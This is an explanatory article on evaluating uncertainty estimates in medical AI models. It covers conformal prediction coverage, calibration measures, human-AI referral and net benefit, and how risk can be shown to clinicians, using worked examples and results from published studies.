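Conformal prediction guarantees that a new patient's set contains the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new patient and the 99 calibration patients all come from the same source in no particular order, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, and whenever it does, the true diagnosis is in the set. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) also gives an upper limit on this probability of 1 ÷ (n + 1) above the target, which is 91% here.

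Statisticians call patients exchangeable when their order carries no information. Patients drawn at random from one hospital over one period are exchangeable. If the calibration patients all came in winter and the new ones come in summer, the patients may not be exchangeable.

The argument holds even if the model is poor. De Jong and colleagues point out that prediction sets built from a poor uncertainty score still reach the promised coverage rate, but each set may list many possible answers.

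The guarantee also holds on average over the choice of calibration patients, although a hospital normally calibrates only once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested how much this matters with a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. They calibrated it many times with a 90% coverage target. Coverage fell below 85% in 19% of the calibrations that used ten images and in none that used 200.

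The 19% is close to what the theory predicts. With ten calibration patients, the formula for k gives 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. It covers fewer than 85% of future patients only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85%, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 99 calibration patients, a hospital's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around the 90% target.

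### Patients hidden by the average

Suppose a hospital uses the software on 900 patients with common diseases and 100 with rare ones. The sets contain the true diagnosis for 837 of the patients with common diseases (93%) and 63 of those with rare ones (63%). The overall rate, known as marginal coverage, is 900 out of 1,000, so the software meets its 90% target while missing more than a third of the rare diagnoses.

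Coverage can differ much more than this between groups. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in hospital from the first day of intensive care data, using 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals. One model's prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died.

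Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so a program that answered "survives" for everyone would have had a coverage of about 90%. The 16.1% coverage of deaths also depended heavily on the model's probability scale. When You and colleagues multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and calibrated again, coverage of deaths rose to 59.3%; when they divided the odds by four, it fell to 2.4%. Neither change affected the ranking of patients, and overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC and overall coverage could not have told the three versions apart.

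### Calibrating each group separately

Developers can instead calculate a separate threshold for each group of patients, a method known as Mondrian calibration. The guarantee then applies within each group, as long as the group's calibration patients and future patients are exchangeable.

The groups can also be the diagnoses. This works even when the true diagnosis is unknown, because the software compares each candidate diagnosis with its own threshold. Suppose the threshold among calibration patients with pulmonary embolism is 0.96. The set then includes embolism whenever its probability is at least 0.04. If the other thresholds stayed the same, the patient in the first example would get a set of pneumonia, heart failure and embolism.

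Each group needs enough calibration patients of its own. At a 90% target, a group with eight calibration patients has no usable threshold, because k is 9, which exceeds the number of patients, so the software has to include every answer. Nine patients are enough to compute a threshold, but the experiment by Kladny and colleagues suggests that reliable coverage requires about 200. If one patient in 100 has a rare disease, finding 200 means collecting records from about 20,000 people.

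Protecting coverage for a group can also make the sets much less informative. When You et al. calibrated by both predicted risk and outcome, coverage among patients who died (the share whose set included "dies") rose from 16.1% to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients received a set containing both "survives" and "dies".

A group can meet the coverage target across all hospitals combined but miss it at individual ones. For example, 85% coverage at one hospital and 95% at another can average out to a 90% target. You et al. also grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement. With a logistic regression, this brought the worse-covered of the two groups 1.9 percentage points closer to the target when they pooled the hospitals, but only about half a point closer on average when they assessed each hospital separately.

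### Coverage at a new hospital

The patients at a new hospital are often not exchangeable with the calibration patients. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, measured the effect on software that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, using five grades from no disease to the most advanced form. They trained and calibrated the software on one Indian dataset, then applied it unchanged to 455 photographs from another Indian eye clinic.

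They compared the simple probability score with a method that allows only adjacent grades in a set. Without this restriction, a set can contain mild and severe disease but leave out moderate disease, which makes little sense to an ophthalmologist. The table gives the results for one network at a 90% target.

| | Probability score | Adjacent grades only |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on the original dataset | 90.5% | 94.0% |
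| Coverage at the outside clinic | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| Coverage of severe disease there | 30.2% | 71.0% |
| Average number of grades per set there | 1.39 | 1.87 |

Severe disease made up about 5% of the training photographs but 18% of those at the outside clinic, where the cameras also differed. With the simple score, the average set grew only from 1.20 to 1.39 grades, so set size gave ophthalmologists little warning that the software was now missing a third of the true grades. Restricting sets to adjacent grades helped with severe disease because a run of adjacent grades often includes the severe one. With another network and a 95% target, this method covered 94.5% of severe cases at the outside clinic, but its sets contained three of the five grades on average.

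In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, coverage fell less, from 90.4% to 84.2%, on a different collection of skin photographs. The average prediction set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses, and the share of patients with a single diagnosis in their set fell from 51% to 26%. A clinic could have noticed that drop before it had confirmed diagnoses.

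*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that four of five models for chronic kidney disease met the 90% coverage target on the dataset used to develop them. On a demonstration set of hospital records, all five had coverage between 21% and 25%. Picking "disease" or "no disease" at random would have covered half the patients. The demonstration set was a stress test, so these figures are better evidence of how badly the method can fail than of what a typical hospital should expect.

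If developers know how new patients differ from the calibration patients, they can give more weight to the calibration patients who most resemble the new ones. This corrects for a different mix of patients, but not for a change in how the same measurements relate to the outcome. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* sorts pancreatic tumours into two subtypes. Its coverage on another group of patients was about 85%, against a 95% target, with or without such weights.

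A hospital can instead calculate a new threshold from its own patients if the software shows its probabilities. This restores the guarantee for later patients who are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, though the prediction sets will be large if the model performs poorly at that hospital. Clinicians have to confirm the diagnoses of perhaps 200 local patients, and someone has to repeat the work when the scanner, the referral rules or the mix of patients changes.

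### Whether the sets are useful

A method can reach any coverage target by including every possible answer in its prediction sets, but a radiologist learns nothing from such sets. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, a study of grading the narrowing of the spinal canal, reports that one method reached 100% coverage at a 95% target by putting all four grades in its sets.

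A set of eight can still be useful when there are many more possibilities. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* (Pontikos, Woof et al., 2025) describes an ensemble of 15 networks that predicts which of 63 genes is causing a patient's inherited eye disease. At a 90% target, its sets contained the true gene for 90.5% of patients and listed 8.1 genes on average. A geneticist could use this list to decide which findings in a patient's genetic test to examine first.

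Pontikos and colleagues reported how often the true gene was among Eye2Gene's top five predictions at five outside centres, but not the coverage of the conformal sets there. The top-five figure ranged from 70.4% in Tokyo to 93.9% in São Paulo, mostly because different genes were common at each centre. These differences also break exchangeability, so the 90.5% coverage may not hold at every centre.

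For a yes-or-no question, a prediction set is useful only if it contains a single answer, and few sets may do so. In *Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction*, Kodji, Attaoua and colleagues (2026) used genetic scores, age at diagnosis and a few other details to predict complications in people with type 2 diabetes. They trained their model on 4,098 trial participants of European ancestry and tested it on three ancestry groups in the UK Biobank, a large research database. At an error rate of about 5%, only 10.3% of the 17,574 White British participants received a single answer for stroke, and 20.7% did for reduced kidney function.

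Single answers can be wrong more than 5% of the time even when the overall error rate is 5%. A set with both answers can never be wrong, so all the errors may fall on the few patients who receive a single answer. If 10 of 100 patients receive one, five errors would make half of those answers wrong. Among the White British participants with single answers for stroke, only 11% of the positive predictions were correct, compared with 98% of the negative ones.

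Kodji and colleagues compared these results with an ordinary logistic regression that answered only for the same share of patients, chosen from those with the highest and lowest risks. The two approaches ranked patients about equally well. The conformal version also let users choose an error rate in advance, which it met in most settings, but it did not make the underlying predictions more accurate. The evidence for the smaller ancestry groups is limited, since only 153 African or Caribbean participants received a single answer for stroke, and ten of them had had a stroke.

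Even a set of reasonable length may list the wrong alternatives. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026), four experts each labelled the same 438 image tiles from cervical smears as normal, low-grade change, high-grade change or artefact. The conformal sets usually contained the majority label but matched the experts' full set of labels in only about a third of cases, partly because they added categories that no expert had chosen. A doctor who knows that the set has 95% coverage might assume that every label in it deserves attention.

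A short set does not prove that an image resembles the training data either. Hagos and colleagues added noise to the tiles and found that the sets grew for only one of three networks. With bone marrow images, which none of the networks had been trained on, the sets again grew for only one network, but a different one.

### What 90% means for one patient

The 90% rate is an average over many patients, so the chance that the list contains a particular patient's true diagnosis can be higher or lower. In the worked example, pneumonia and heart failure have a combined probability of 0.85. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, a list of these two diagnoses is right for 85% of patients with these probabilities, and a list of pneumonia alone is right for 95% of patients whose probability of pneumonia is 0.95. The chance ranges from zero for an empty list to 100% for a list of every possible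 diagnosis.

Some descriptions of the method can suggest that the guarantee applies to each patient. Bhattacharyya and colleagues correctly state the guarantee as an average, but they also write that the method provides "a confidence bound for each patient". The size of the set varies from patient to patient, but the guaranteed rate is an average over the population.

Every medical probability, even a 31% risk of sepsis, describes a group, as defenders of conformal prediction can point out, but the group behind the conformal 90% is far broader because it includes everyone the calibration patients represent, whatever their recorded values. Calibrating separately by age or diagnosis narrows the group but requires more data. This narrowing cannot continue down to the individual. Barber et al. (2021), cited by You et al., proved that without further assumptions no method can guarantee useful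 sets with 90% coverage for every exact combination of measurements.

The 90% guarantee is therefore more useful for planning than for decisions about a single patient. A hospital planning for 5,000 patients a year can expect up to about 500 prediction sets to omit the true diagnosis, and can decide whether its other checks would catch these omissions. A doctor with one patient should also see the probabilities of the listed diagnoses.

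### Choices for clinicians

The coverage guarantee holds for any error rate, so someone has to choose one. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of advanced lung cancer, used a coverage target of 80%. A target of 90% or 95% would have left many more patients with both "responder" and "non-responder" in their prediction set. But an 80% target allows the set to miss the true outcome for one patient in five. An oncologist could judge whether that is acceptable, depending on whether the prediction would lead to an extra scan or end a treatment.

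Clinicians also know which groups need their own guarantee. In the study by You et al., an automatic rule grouped patients by the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals. With one model in the 82-hospital data, grouping by whether staff had measured lactate left a gap of 2.0 percentage points from the target, compared with 2.6 for the automatic choice. The automatic choice did better in records from a single hospital. Lactate has the advantage that an intensive care doctor can explain why patients without the test might differ from the rest.

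Studies also need a rule for empty sets, which occur when no answer meets the threshold. Hasan and colleagues always kept the most likely grade, which hides the empty set from the doctor. The lung cancer study replaced an empty set with both answers, and the pancreatic study withheld the prediction. The sepsis model COMPOSER also uses a conformal method to reject unfamiliar cases.

Some diagnoses are too dangerous to miss at the ordinary error rate. In the worked example, the software dropped pulmonary embolism because its probability was only 0.05, but many doctors would want to rule out a condition that can kill within hours. Developers could give embolism its own error rate of 1%, but they would need at least 99 calibration patients with confirmed embolism. They could also keep it on the list for every breathless patient until a test excludes it. That rule needs no calibration data and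 cannot lower coverage, but it makes most lists longer, and doctors may stop noticing an entry that is always there. Emergency doctors would have to decide which symptoms trigger the rule and which test result ends it.

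## Testing whether uncertainty estimates can be relied on

A hospital can check the coverage of a prediction set by counting how often the set contains the true diagnosis. Most other uncertainty estimates come with no guaranteed rate, so a team has to test whether a high score is informative. Few researchers publish such tests. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of machine learning articles published in nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023. Only 3.7% mentioned validation on outside data, and 0.3% mentioned quantifying or managing uncertainty. The search missed tests that appeared only in the main text.

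The easiest tests to run require only the model's predictions and the patients' outcomes, so a team would normally run them first. Later tests require patients from other hospitals, and the hardest ones to run require clinicians to read the same cases as the model.

### Comparing predicted and observed risk

A calibration plot shows whether the model's predicted risks match what happened. The team groups patients by predicted risk and plots each group's average prediction against the share of its patients who had the event. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

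The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |average predicted risk − observed rate|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Average predicted risk | Observed rate | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 4% | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| 300 | 20% | 26% | 6 points | 1.8 points |
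| 100 | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 1.5 points |

The model overstates the risk by 15 percentage points for the 100 patients whom doctors are most likely to treat. The ECE is only 3.9 percentage points because it averages in the smaller errors for the 600 low-risk patients. Comparing total events reveals even less of the problem, since the model predicted 150 and 147 occurred.

The ECE also depends on how the team groups the patients. A model that gave all 1,000 patients the average risk of 14.7% would have an ECE of zero but be useless. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, therefore treat the plot, with confidence intervals, as the main tool. They demonstrate it with data from 894 women who had surgery, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX ranked the women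 well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted, and the plot showed that it underestimated risk at almost every level.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = [(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²] ÷ N

A patient with a predicted risk of 80% adds 0.04 to the Brier score's sum of squared errors if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a model needs both good calibration and good ranking to get a low score. The score also depends on how common the event is. Giving every patient the average risk yields 0.25 if half of them have the event and 0.09 if a tenth do, so a score of 0.10 could be excellent in the first case but is worse than using no model in the second. Dividing the score by this baseline and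 subtracting the result from 1 gives the scaled Brier score, which is 0 for a model that does only as well as the average risk and 1 for a perfect model.

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) shows why a team needs more than one measure. The model predicts deaths in intensive care. In records from outside hospitals, its raw probabilities had a Brier score of 0.174, worse than the 0.105 from giving every patient the average risk. After the researchers recalibrated the probabilities on patients from the original source, the score at the outside hospitals improved to 0.088, but the calibration slope there was only 0.72, below the ideal of 1.

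A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. If the average risk is otherwise right, a slope of 0.72 means that a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 83%. On patients from the original source, the slope was between 0.90 and 0.98. The researchers conclude that any new hospital would have to recalibrate the model on its own patients.

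Calibration measures can also disagree on the same patients. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, a neural network had a Brier score similar to those of four older methods, but its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.076 was worse than all of theirs.

### Finding the wrong predictions

Calibration tests the predicted probability, but many methods also produce a separate uncertainty score, such as the disagreement among the models in an ensemble. The ensemble's average prediction can be well calibrated even if this disagreement is unrelated to its errors. To test the score, a team ranks the cases from most to least uncertain and checks whether the errors are concentrated among the most uncertain ones.

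In the genetic disease study, the most uncertain third of cases contained 60% of the errors, compared with the roughly 33% expected if uncertainty scores were random. When the network made predictions only for the 70% of cases with the least uncertainty, its accuracy rose above 95%.

Researchers often summarise this test with an AUROC for errors, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) compared 13 methods on X-rays labelled for 14 findings. Most scored between 0.70 and 0.75. With these methods, a doctor who saw one right and one wrong prediction and trusted the less uncertain one would trust the wrong prediction 25% to 30% of the time.

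Another version of the test removes the most uncertain cases step by step and tracks accuracy on the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* applied this to software that recognises hand gestures from muscle signals in 83 people. An ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and evidential deep learning were each right about 51% of the time on the full data. Without the most uncertain half of the cases, accuracy rose to about 68% for the first three methods. It fell to about 40% for evidential deep learning, which means that the predictions this method marked as most uncertain were right more often than the rest.

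A method can perform well when it is allowed to withhold uncertain predictions and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) introduces MedCertAIn, which outperformed other methods at predicting three-month mortality when uncertain predictions could be withheld, but a deep ensemble had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Hospitals need good calibration if they want to show patients a percentage, whereas sorting cases for review depends on ranking them correctly.

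### Unfamiliar cases

A team that tests only on patients like those in the training data cannot know whether the uncertainty will rise when the patients change. Baur and colleagues mixed ordinary chest X-rays with copies they had damaged by adding noise, blurring or covering parts of the image. The chance that a damaged image had a higher uncertainty score than an ordinary one ranged from 55% to 99%, depending on the method and network type. The methods differed much more here than in the error test. Deep ensembles did well with both types of network.

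Damaged copies of images are easy to make, but they may not resemble what a hospital will encounter. A black strip across an image is easier to notice than a small change in scanner settings. Korreman and Ren describe unfamiliarity as a spectrum, which suggests testing several degrees of change instead of one. They also warn that calibration tends to worsen outside the training data, so the team should repeat the earlier tests on the unfamiliar cases.

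A warning about an unfamiliar case is unnecessary if the model handles the case correctly. Suppose a new scanner prints its logo in the corner of every X-ray, but the model still reads the X-rays correctly. A method that flags all of them would get a perfect score for detecting unfamiliar images, and radiologists would soon learn to ignore its warnings. The team testing the method therefore needs to know how many flagged cases the model got wrong, as well as how many were unfamiliar.

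A useful uncertainty score must rise as accuracy falls. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) reports an average disagreement of 0.002 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.013 with a deep ensemble for the same task, but the higher average does not prove that the ensemble is better at detecting errors. The software's outlines became much less accurate on images from outside the training data, so the test is whether each method's score rose on those images.

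*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested the reliability of uncertainty estimates in patients with sepsis, using gene activity to predict death in groups of patients kept out of training. Withholding uncertain predictions sometimes improved performance on the remaining patients, but only where the confidence estimates stayed reliable in the new group. Abstention can therefore fail at hospitals whose patients differ from those in the training data, where it is most needed.

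### Results by patient group and hospital

A model can appear well calibrated across all patients while making opposite errors in different groups. If a population has equal numbers of women and men, and a model gives every patient a 20% risk when the observed rate is 25% in women and 15% in men, the overall calibration plot shows no error. Lechuga López and colleagues want researchers to report uncertainty separately by age, sex, ethnicity and type of disease, and found that current work often lacks such comparisons. The chest X-ray benchmark doesn't include them for any of its six tasks.

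The team should repeat the calibration and error tests in each patient group. An uncertainty score might flag 70% of the errors in white patients and 40% in Black patients, even if the model makes the same number of errors in both. The share of cases that the software refers to clinicians also matters, because a group with more referrals may wait longer for a result.

Uncertainty estimates are difficult to test in small groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite an early rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome category. If an ethnic group makes up 4% of a hospital's patients and 10% of that group has the disease, finding 100 patients with the disease requires 1,000 patients from the group, or about 25,000 patients overall. A hospital that cannot collect that many can still report the group's result with a wide confidence interval,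 which is more honest than leaving the group out.

Clinicians can help choose patient groups to test separately that a database does not list. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues drew separate calibration plots for women before and after menopause, a division that a gynaecologist would think of sooner than an engineer would. Each hospital also needs its own calibration plot, because hospitals differ in how their staff measure, refer and treat patients.

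### Counting the clinicians' errors

Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases. The hospital sends the 200 most uncertain cases to clinicians, which include 50 of the errors. The model now makes 30 errors in the remaining 800 cases, so its error rate falls from 8% to 3.75%. A developer could report this as a success even though the 200 referred patients still need a diagnosis.

| | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Total |
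|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers all 1,000 cases | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Clinicians err on 15% of the 200 referred cases | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Clinicians err on 30% of the 200 referred cases | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Referral reduces the total number of errors only if clinicians err on fewer than 25% of the 200 referred cases, because the model was wrong on 50 of them. Clinicians' average error rate over all patients is not enough to determine this, since cases on which the model is uncertain may also be hard for people. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which radiologists made more mistakes on the exams about which the AI was more uncertain.

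The test therefore has to include the clinicians, as Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, argue. They calculate a joint error rate:

Joint error rate = (model's errors on the cases it keeps + clinicians' errors on the cases it refers) ÷ all cases

A curve can show how the combined error rate of the model and clinicians changes with the share of cases referred to clinicians, from none to all. If the uncertainty score is no better than chance, the curve is a straight line between the model's error rate and the clinicians'. With a good score, the curve dips below both ends, and its lowest point shows what share of cases to refer.

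Konuk and colleagues tried this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. Laboratory examination of the tissue had established each diagnosis. Sixty-six doctors assessed the cases, with about 14 assessing each one. The researchers tested seven ways of estimating uncertainty on images from hospitals and devices represented in training, from two hospitals left out of training, and from 15 ultrasound devices left out of training.

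With the right share of cases referred to doctors, doctors and AI together did better than either alone in all three settings. On the unfamiliar devices, the combination improved the F1 score (a measure that combines the share of cancers found with the share of positive results that are correct) by about 4% while taking 75% less of the doctors' time. But referring too many cases made the results worse. On data from familiar hospitals, temperature scaling worked best when doctors read 5% of cases, compared with 40% for SVGD, a method that trains several deliberately different networks together.

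The table shows some of the results. The joint F1 scores are averages over all referral rates from 0 to 50%, calculated from the areas that Konuk and colleagues report.

| Method | ECE, familiar hospitals | AUROC for errors, familiar hospitals | Joint F1, familiar hospitals | Joint F1, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.047 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.053 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
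| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SVGD | 0.051 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.027 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

SVGD was the best of the seven methods at separating its correct predictions from its incorrect ones, but its F1 score on familiar hospitals was the lowest, so it had more errors to find. The ensemble had the best calibration at those hospitals but did not help doctors more than the other methods did. Only 278 test patients came from familiar hospitals, so the small differences in joint F1 could easily be due to chance. The ensemble had a slight advantage at new hospitals.

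The paper's reviewers, whose comments are public, raised two objections. The method needs a human reading of every test case, which many teams cannot obtain. It also assumes that the AI makes the decision alone in cases where it is confident, whereas a physician usually makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Konuk and colleagues replied that physicians' use of the AI's output could be tested only in a prospective study where doctors work with the software, and that they planned one.

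Old readings also may not show how doctors would read once the software has removed the easy cases, because doctors may read the harder mix that remains differently. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* lists this as a limitation of the breast screening study, which also used past readings.

The doctors in the test must resemble those who will receive the referrals. Experts, with a median of 17 years' experience, scored about 5 F1 points higher than non-experts, with a median of five years. A hospital where junior doctors read the referred scans at night cannot assume that the experts' curve applies.

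### Usefulness for the decision

The count above gives every error the same weight. Suppose the model's 80 errors before referral were 10 missed cancers and 70 false alarms, and the 60 after referral were 20 missed cancers and 40 false alarms. If a missed cancer does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the harm rises from 160 to 220 units, although the number of errors falls by a quarter.

F1 does not solve this problem. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their criteria. A wrong model can score higher on F1 than the correct one, and F1 mixes accuracy with usefulness without properly weighing the harms.

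They recommend net benefit, which counts the patients whom a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily:

Net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

N is the number of patients, and t is the risk at which the doctor would treat. A surgeon who would perform advanced surgery at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer. Each false positive therefore counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

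At this threshold, ADNEX selected 578 of the 894 women for advanced surgery. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not:

414 ÷ 894 − (164 ÷ 894) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.44

Operating on no one has a net benefit of zero. Advanced surgery for everyone would have treated all 434 cancers but led to 460 unnecessary operations, for a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that policy, the model spared 296 women an unnecessary operation but missed 20 cancers. Those 20 count as much as 180 unnecessary operations, so the model's net advantage is equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations.

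The answer depends on how much weight people give each error. If a missed cancer counted as much as 19 unnecessary operations, the same selection of patients would do worse than operating on everyone, because the 20 missed cancers would count as much as 380 unnecessary operations, more than the selection avoided. The surgeon would then have to use a 5% threshold, at which the model again did better than operating on everyone or on no one.

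ADNEX also shows how the wrong measure can make an improvement look like a decline. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's underestimated risks, its scores improved on all the measures that only correct probabilities can maximise, but its accuracy and F1 got much worse. With higher predicted risks, the model found more of the cancers but also flagged more women without cancer, and neither accuracy nor F1 accounts for a missed cancer being the more serious error.

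A team can test an uncertainty estimate by calculating net benefit twice, once for decisions based on the predicted risk alone and once with uncertain cases referred to clinicians. If the two figures are equal, the estimate has not improved the decisions, however well it performed in the earlier tests. Net benefit does not include the clinicians' time, so the team has to consider that separately.

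Good results on past records cannot show what happens once doctors use a model. Suppose a model predicts that patients with a certain tumour will die soon, and doctors stop treating them. The patients die, and the model appears accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues found that such self-fulfilling predictions can harm patients while the model stays well calibrated. They want evaluations to measure how a model affects treatment decisions and patients.

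### Comparisons of methods

No method wins consistently on clinical data. The four comparisons with results on both error ranking and calibration came out as follows.

| Data | Best at ranking or withholding uncertain cases | Best calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 13 methods | Ensembles among the best | SWAG overall, with most methods close on ECE |
| Muscle signals from 83 people | Ordinary network, dropout and deep ensemble about equal | Ordinary network |
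| Hospital data, three-month mortality | MedCertAIn | Deep ensemble |
| Ovarian ultrasound, seven methods | SVGD or SWAG, depending on the setting | Deep ensemble at familiar hospitals, SVGD at new ones |

SWAG saves a network's weights at several points in training and draws new sets of weights from a bell curve fitted to them.

Ensembles are the safest first choice for a team with the resources to run them. Baur and colleagues recommend them as the most reliable methods across their tasks, and in the ultrasound study they held up slightly better than the other methods at new hospitals. But on the muscle signals, the ensemble was worse calibrated than an ordinary network, with an ECE of 0.133 compared with 0.024. Without comparing the two, a team could choose an ensemble that makes calibration worse.

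The evidence against evidential deep learning is more consistent. Its ECE was about 0.4 on the chest X-rays, where almost all the other methods stayed below 0.04, and 0.341 on the muscle signals. However, it detected damaged X-rays well with one type of network. Baur and colleagues had to adapt the method to images with several findings and used settings from tests on ordinary photographs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

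Comparisons of uncertainty methods depend on how each method is scored and tuned. For each method, Baur and colleagues calculated up to three uncertainty scores and reported the best one for each task, but a hospital could not know in advance which score would be best. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, a comparison for head and neck radiotherapy, set the dropout rate to the value that ranked patients' outcomes best. Dropout might have ranked differently among the methods if the rate had been chosen for its uncertainty estimates.

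Earlier benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. Lechuga López and colleagues describe one from 2022, in which Band and colleagues tested Bayesian methods on diabetic eye disease using measures designed for that task. Newer comparisons cover more methods and kinds of data, but of the four in the table, only the ultrasound study counted what doctors did with the referred cases.

### What developers cannot settle alone

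Lechuga López and colleagues propose a standard evaluation with four parts: ordinary performance measures such as accuracy and AUROC, the effect of referring uncertain cases to people, calibration, and detection of out-of-distribution cases. Developers can do most of the calculations themselves, but they cannot decide alone what should count as an error, a correct answer or a realistic change.

The first part of the framework, which includes F1, has no measure that weighs one error against another. The weights have to come from people who know the consequences of each error. When Van Calster and colleagues discussed ADNEX with clinicians from several countries, the reasonable thresholds for advanced surgery ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as being as bad as 19 unnecessary operations, while a 40% threshold treats it as being as bad as one and a half. A developer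 who picks a single threshold in that range has made a medical decision. Reporting net benefit over the whole range lets each hospital see the result at its own threshold. Patients may also weigh the errors differently from their doctors.

How well calibrated a model appears depends on which answer counts as correct. Suppose three radiologists read each of 100 scans, and on every scan two see a tumour and one does not. A model gives each scan a 67% probability of showing a tumour. If the majority decides, all 100 scans count as having a tumour, and the model's estimates are 33 percentage points too low. If one randomly chosen radiologist labels each scan, about 67 count as having a tumour, and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. Using biopsies as the labels might give a third result.

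Konuk and colleagues avoided this problem because every patient had a tissue diagnosis. Tumour outlines on scans often have no comparable reference standard. Korreman and Ren point out that uncertainty within the range of disagreement between experts can be clinically acceptable. Radiotherapists would have to say how far two outlines can differ before the difference affects treatment.

The chest X-ray benchmark allows a related check, because its labels mark some findings as uncertain. The models' uncertainty scores were only slightly higher for these findings than for the rest, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.62 for almost all the methods. A developer could treat this as a failure, but a radiologist reviewing the images might find that some of the labels reflect cautious wording in a report rather than a difficult image.

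Developers also need help choosing realistic unfamiliar cases. They can blur an image with one line of code, but hospital staff may know that the hospital will replace its scanner in the spring or start accepting patients from a children's clinic. Staff can supply scans from the new machine or the clinic before the software goes into use, and the team can repeat the tests on those scans.

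## Showing uncertainty to clinicians and what it changes

A team that has tested its uncertainty estimates still has to decide how to display them to clinicians. The table shows one result in five formats. The result is from BASH-GN, the public sleep apnoea calculator that returned 30.9% and "low risk" for a test patient, but the interval is invented.

| Format | What the screen might show | What the reader has to guess |
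|---|---|---|
| Probability | Risk of sleep apnoea: 31% | What the 31% is a share of |
| Interval | Risk of sleep apnoea: 31% (24 to 39%) | Which causes of uncertainty the range includes |
| Natural frequency | Of 100 people with the same answers, 31 have sleep apnoea | Whether this patient resembles those people |
| Category | Low risk | Where the cut-off is and how close the patient is to it |
| Words | Sleep apnoea is possible | How likely "possible" is |

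A natural frequency expresses a risk as a count of people, such as 31 in 100. Many readers find a count easier to understand than a percentage, and a developer who writes one has to say which people it describes. Software can also draw it as a grid of 100 small figures with 31 coloured in. Only six of the 130 deployed systems in the scoping review used natural frequencies.

Risk categories are quick to read but don't show the cut-off. One of the deployed systems calls every risk below 50% low, so a patient with a 49% chance of the event is labelled "low risk". Colours can also mislead, because green means low risk in one system, while a greener display means a smaller error in another. A doctor who uses both could mistake a confident prediction of a dangerous complication for a sign of low risk.

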